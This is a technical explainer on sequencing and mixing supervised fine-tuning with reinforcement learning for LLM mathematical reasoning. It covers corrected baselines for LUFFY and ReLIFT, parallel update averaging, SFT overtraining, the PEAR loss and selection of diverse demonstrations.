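Limozin and colleagues attribute the result to denser rewards. After SFT, Qwen started RL with more than 80% of its rollouts correct, and Llama with about 60%. On Llama, the mixed-policy methods LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and stayed below 30% for all 500 steps. On this view, a mixed-policy method has to teach the model the basics and refine them at the same time, while its rollouts provide little to learn from.

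That explanation works well for Llama. If every question had a pass rate of 2%, only 15% of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers. At a pass rate of 60%, 98% would. The explanation is less convincing for Qwen. At a pass rate of 80%, the share of mixed groups falls to 83%, so a higher reward doesn't always mean more to learn from. ReLIFT's original run also needed demonstrations for only about 11% of its questions, so Qwen usually found at least one correct answer without help.

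For Qwen, the amount of imitation may matter more. With Ma's settings, the SFT stage processes 138,000 demonstrations over three passes, about sixteen times as many as ReLIFT, and its learning rate is fifty times higher. DeepSeek-R1 is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so Qwen may simply learn more when it imitates more of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The high reward at the start of RL should also be discounted somewhat, because the model had already trained on solutions to the same questions. Limozin and colleagues didn't vary the number of demonstrations separately from their timing, which could distinguish these explanations.

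### How far the correction reaches

The corrected comparison covers two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, trained only on mathematics. LUFFY and ReLIFT were each retrained once, with their original settings. Some mixed-policy methods might improve with better settings, as the SFT baselines did. HPT's developers haven't described their SFT baseline in detail, so outsiders can't confirm that the bugs affected it. Limozin and colleagues list CHORD, UFT, SuperRL and MIFO among the other methods whose baselines may need checking, but didn't test those methods.

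They also didn't try a mixed-policy method on a model that had already been through a sound SFT stage. This may be the most useful untested combination. SFT would give the model a high pass rate on most questions, and a method like ReLIFT could then supply demonstrations only for the few it still couldn't solve. The papers on mixed-policy methods don't test it either, because they present their methods as replacements for a separate SFT stage.

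Later work has started to take the correction into account. Bansal and colleagues cite it as a warning about the published comparisons. Yan and colleagues, who developed FEST, reimplemented HPT, ReLIFT, LUFFY, CHORD, SRFT and MIFO in one codebase to keep software differences from distorting the results. When they tried the version of SRFT in HPT's published code, training collapsed repeatedly. They also suspect that a low learning rate limited the official SRFT model's performance. An independent reproduction of SRFT would be especially valuable because it is the strongest mixed-policy method on mathematics.

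In other settings, the sequential pipeline has performed worse than interleaving in the image experiments of the *Synergy Dilemma* study, worse than mixed training on Song's logic puzzles, and worse than PrefixRL. The sequential baselines in these comparisons differ too much from the corrected baseline for a direct comparison, but the results are a reason not to assume that the mathematics result holds for every task.

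### Averaging the two updates

Bansal and colleagues tried a different way to combine the methods, which they call parallel averaging. At each training step, they start from the current parameters $\theta$ and compute one update from a batch of rollouts and another from a batch of demonstrations. They then apply the average of the two:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{RL}}+\Delta_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

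Each update $\Delta$ comes from its own copy of Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by a running measure of the gradient's size. Large and small steady gradients therefore produce steps of about the same length.

Separate optimizers matter when one method has much larger gradients. Suppose the RL gradient steadily pushes a parameter up with a strength of 0.01, while the SFT gradient pushes it down with a strength of 0.1. A single optimizer would receive a combined downward push of 0.09 and take a full step down, as if RL weren't there. Two optimizers with equal learning rates would produce full steps in opposite directions, which average to zero. If the learning rates differ, the method with the higher rate still has more influence.

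Bansal and colleagues applied the method to their partly pre-trained one-billion-parameter model. At every stage of pre-training they tested, parallel averaging gave the highest pass@32 of any recipe with one demonstration per question, including SFT followed by RL. It also kept the model's general abilities at about the level that RL alone did, while the recipes with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of either RL or SFT alone. (The paper's abstract describes the method as best "across metrics", which doesn't fit this result.)

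This is the best evidence so far that mixing the two signals can add to the gains from a properly run sequence of SFT and then RL. In ReLIFT, an SFT step after every RL step brought the average down to 23.8, but parallel averaging includes SFT in every update and doesn't collapse, so frequent SFT isn't always harmful. The separate optimizers could be the reason, and Bansal and colleagues consider them critical. But their experiments also used shorter solutions and a model still early in its training. Testing parallel averaging with a single shared optimizer would help settle the question.

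Because its pass@1 is lower, the method is better suited to someone who can check many answers automatically, or who plans another stage of RL, than to a user who gets only one answer per question.

### Too much SFT

How well the sequential pipeline works depends on when SFT stops. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of EvoLM-4B on mathematics solutions, one for 2 passes and the other for 32, then ran the same RL on both. The model's pre-training data excludes the test questions. The scores are averages over eight tests, five of them in mathematics.

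| SFT | Entropy after SFT | Score before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 |

The longer SFT stage produced a slightly better model before RL but a worse one after it. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that further training no longer changes the model effectively. During RL, the model with longer SFT had larger gradients, yet its parameters moved less and its reward rose less. Its low entropy may also have hindered RL, because a group of nearly identical answers rarely contains both correct and incorrect ones.

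Liu and colleagues repaired the overtrained model by averaging its parameters equally with those of the original model before starting RL, which raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0. They then reset the small set of neurons that contributed most to the model's overconfident predictions, which raised the score to 17.5. The repaired model scored only 5.4 before RL, so a developer who judged it at that point would have rejected it.

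The effect was less consistent on customer-service tasks, where Qwen3-8B was trained to use software tools. In simulated retail work, the overtrained model scored 70.3 after RL and the moderately trained one scored 78.3. In simulated airline work, the overtrained model did better, at 19.9 against 16.1. The mathematics comparison is also extreme, with 2 passes against 32. The usual three passes over the R1 solutions are much closer to 2, which may be why RL still worked well in the corrected pipeline.

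### Choosing SFT for what RL can do next

Accuracy before RL can be a poor guide to accuracy afterwards, so a developer may need another way to choose the SFT method. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a range of SFT losses on logic puzzles and followed each with identical RL. The rankings before and after RL differed considerably. On Qwen3-1.7B, the loss with the highest accuracy after SFT had the lowest after RL.

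They propose a method called PEAR, which gives each demonstration token a weight that depends on the text after it:

$$G_t=\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, the model being trained, $\pi_\beta$ is the teacher, the model that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is the demonstration's length, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.999. Suppose two more tokens follow. The teacher gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Ignoring the discount, the weight is $0.12/0.72$, or one sixth. PEAR limits each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35, so the weight falls that far only after a long run of tokens to which the student gives lower probabilities than the teacher did.

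The reasoning is that the student learns little from the teacher's first step if it would never continue the way the teacher did, because during RL it would take that step and then continue differently. In the counting problem from the discussion of token weights, the student gives a probability of only 0.01 to switching to the opposite cases. CHORD's token weight nearly removes that token from the loss, but under PEAR the token keeps its weight if the student gives a high probability to the rest of the solution once it has switched.

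PEAR's results support taking later tokens into account when weighting each token. After GRPO, PEAR's average score on mathematics tests was 3 to 5 points higher than ordinary SFT's on four sizes of Qwen3. A version that weighted each token by its own ratio did worse than ordinary SFT on three of the four sizes. However, some of PEAR's benefit may come from its discount, which also concentrates training on the ends of long solutions. A token with 2,000 more tokens after it starts with a weight of only 0.14.

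The largest gain, from 14% to 39%, came on a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. After ordinary SFT and RL, that model solved only 1% of AIME 2024 questions. This low score suggests that SFT on a different teacher's answers had badly damaged the model, so the gain may come mostly from PEAR avoiding that damage.

The same experiments show that an SFT stage before RL can help a lot on unfamiliar tasks. On a second collection of puzzles, Qwen3-4B reached 8% with RL alone, 50% with ordinary SFT first and 60% with PEAR first, even though the SFT examples came from a different collection.

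The choice of demonstrations matters as well as the loss. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues used simple text rules to summarise the sequence of steps in each solution. From the same pool, they selected one set of solutions whose summaries were far apart and another whose summaries were close together. After identical RL, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the diverse set had a pass@8 16.9 points higher than one trained on the similar set, on kinds of puzzle absent from the SFT data. It solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved.

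The diverse selection raised pass@8 by 3 to 6 points on ten mathematics tests even when a single model wrote every solution. But these comparisons are with a deliberately narrow selection, which a developer would be unlikely to choose. The relative gains over random selection and four more elaborate methods ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%.

Zhang and colleagues think diverse solutions help because they make a correct answer possible on more questions, which gives RL more mixed groups. Their count of mixed groups before RL fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, since the diverse and narrow models differed by only five questions out of 64. The evidence for the improvement after RL is much stronger.

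The corrected pipeline used none of these refinements. It trained on one solution per question, all from a single teacher, with the ordinary SFT loss. A sequential pipeline could therefore probably score higher than its 57.0, and a future mixed-policy method would need to be compared with an even stronger baseline.

RL's share of the gain also varies with the task, as Kolekar and colleagues found on public tests of software-tool use. For choosing a single tool, SFT raised accuracy from 82.1% to 93.4% and RL then lowered it to 92.1%, so a developer could stop after SFT. For noticing that a request lacked necessary information, SFT raised accuracy from 61.4% to 68.2%, and RL then raised it to 81.5%.

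### Whole stages in released models

Companies that release large models do alternate between SFT and RL, but they finish one stage before starting the next. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It began with SFT on a few thousand long solutions, followed by RL on reasoning problems. It then used the resulting model to write new solutions, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned the original base model on about 800,000 examples, most of which were these solutions. The last stage was a second round of RL.

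Apart from the length of their phases, DeepSeek's training and ReLIFT differ in which parameters SFT changes and where the demonstrations come from. ReLIFT's SFT steps change the parameters that RL has just trained, using demonstrations from another model. DeepSeek's second SFT stage started again from the base model and passed on the results of RL as text, with reasoning examples from a model of the same family. It therefore couldn't overwrite the earlier RL updates, which is how SFT after RL does harm. Zhao and colleagues call this role consolidation, because such a stage preserves and transfers abilities that the model already has.

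Training in whole stages also lets developers check the model, filter its answers and choose new data before they continue. But if the model keeps failing one kind of question, a staged pipeline may not address the problem until the next round of SFT, while ReLIFT can supply a demonstration within a few steps.

More recent recipes divide RL into stages. The openly published *Rufus-Air* (2026) combines an SFT stage with separate RL stages for reasoning, instruction following and coding. The reasoning and instruction stages sample 16 answers to each of 256 questions per step, while the coding stage began with 64 answers to each of 128 questions. If a question has a pass rate of 1%, a group of 64 answers contains both correct and incorrect ones 47% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of eight. Larger groups can therefore replace some of the demonstrations that an interleaved run would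 need.

Partway through the coding stage, the developers also doubled the maximum answer length from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. They had been excluding unfinished answers from the loss, and as the share of unfinished answers rose, less of each batch was left to learn from. A run that switched between SFT and several kinds of RL every few steps would have to use the same limits throughout or change them at every switch.
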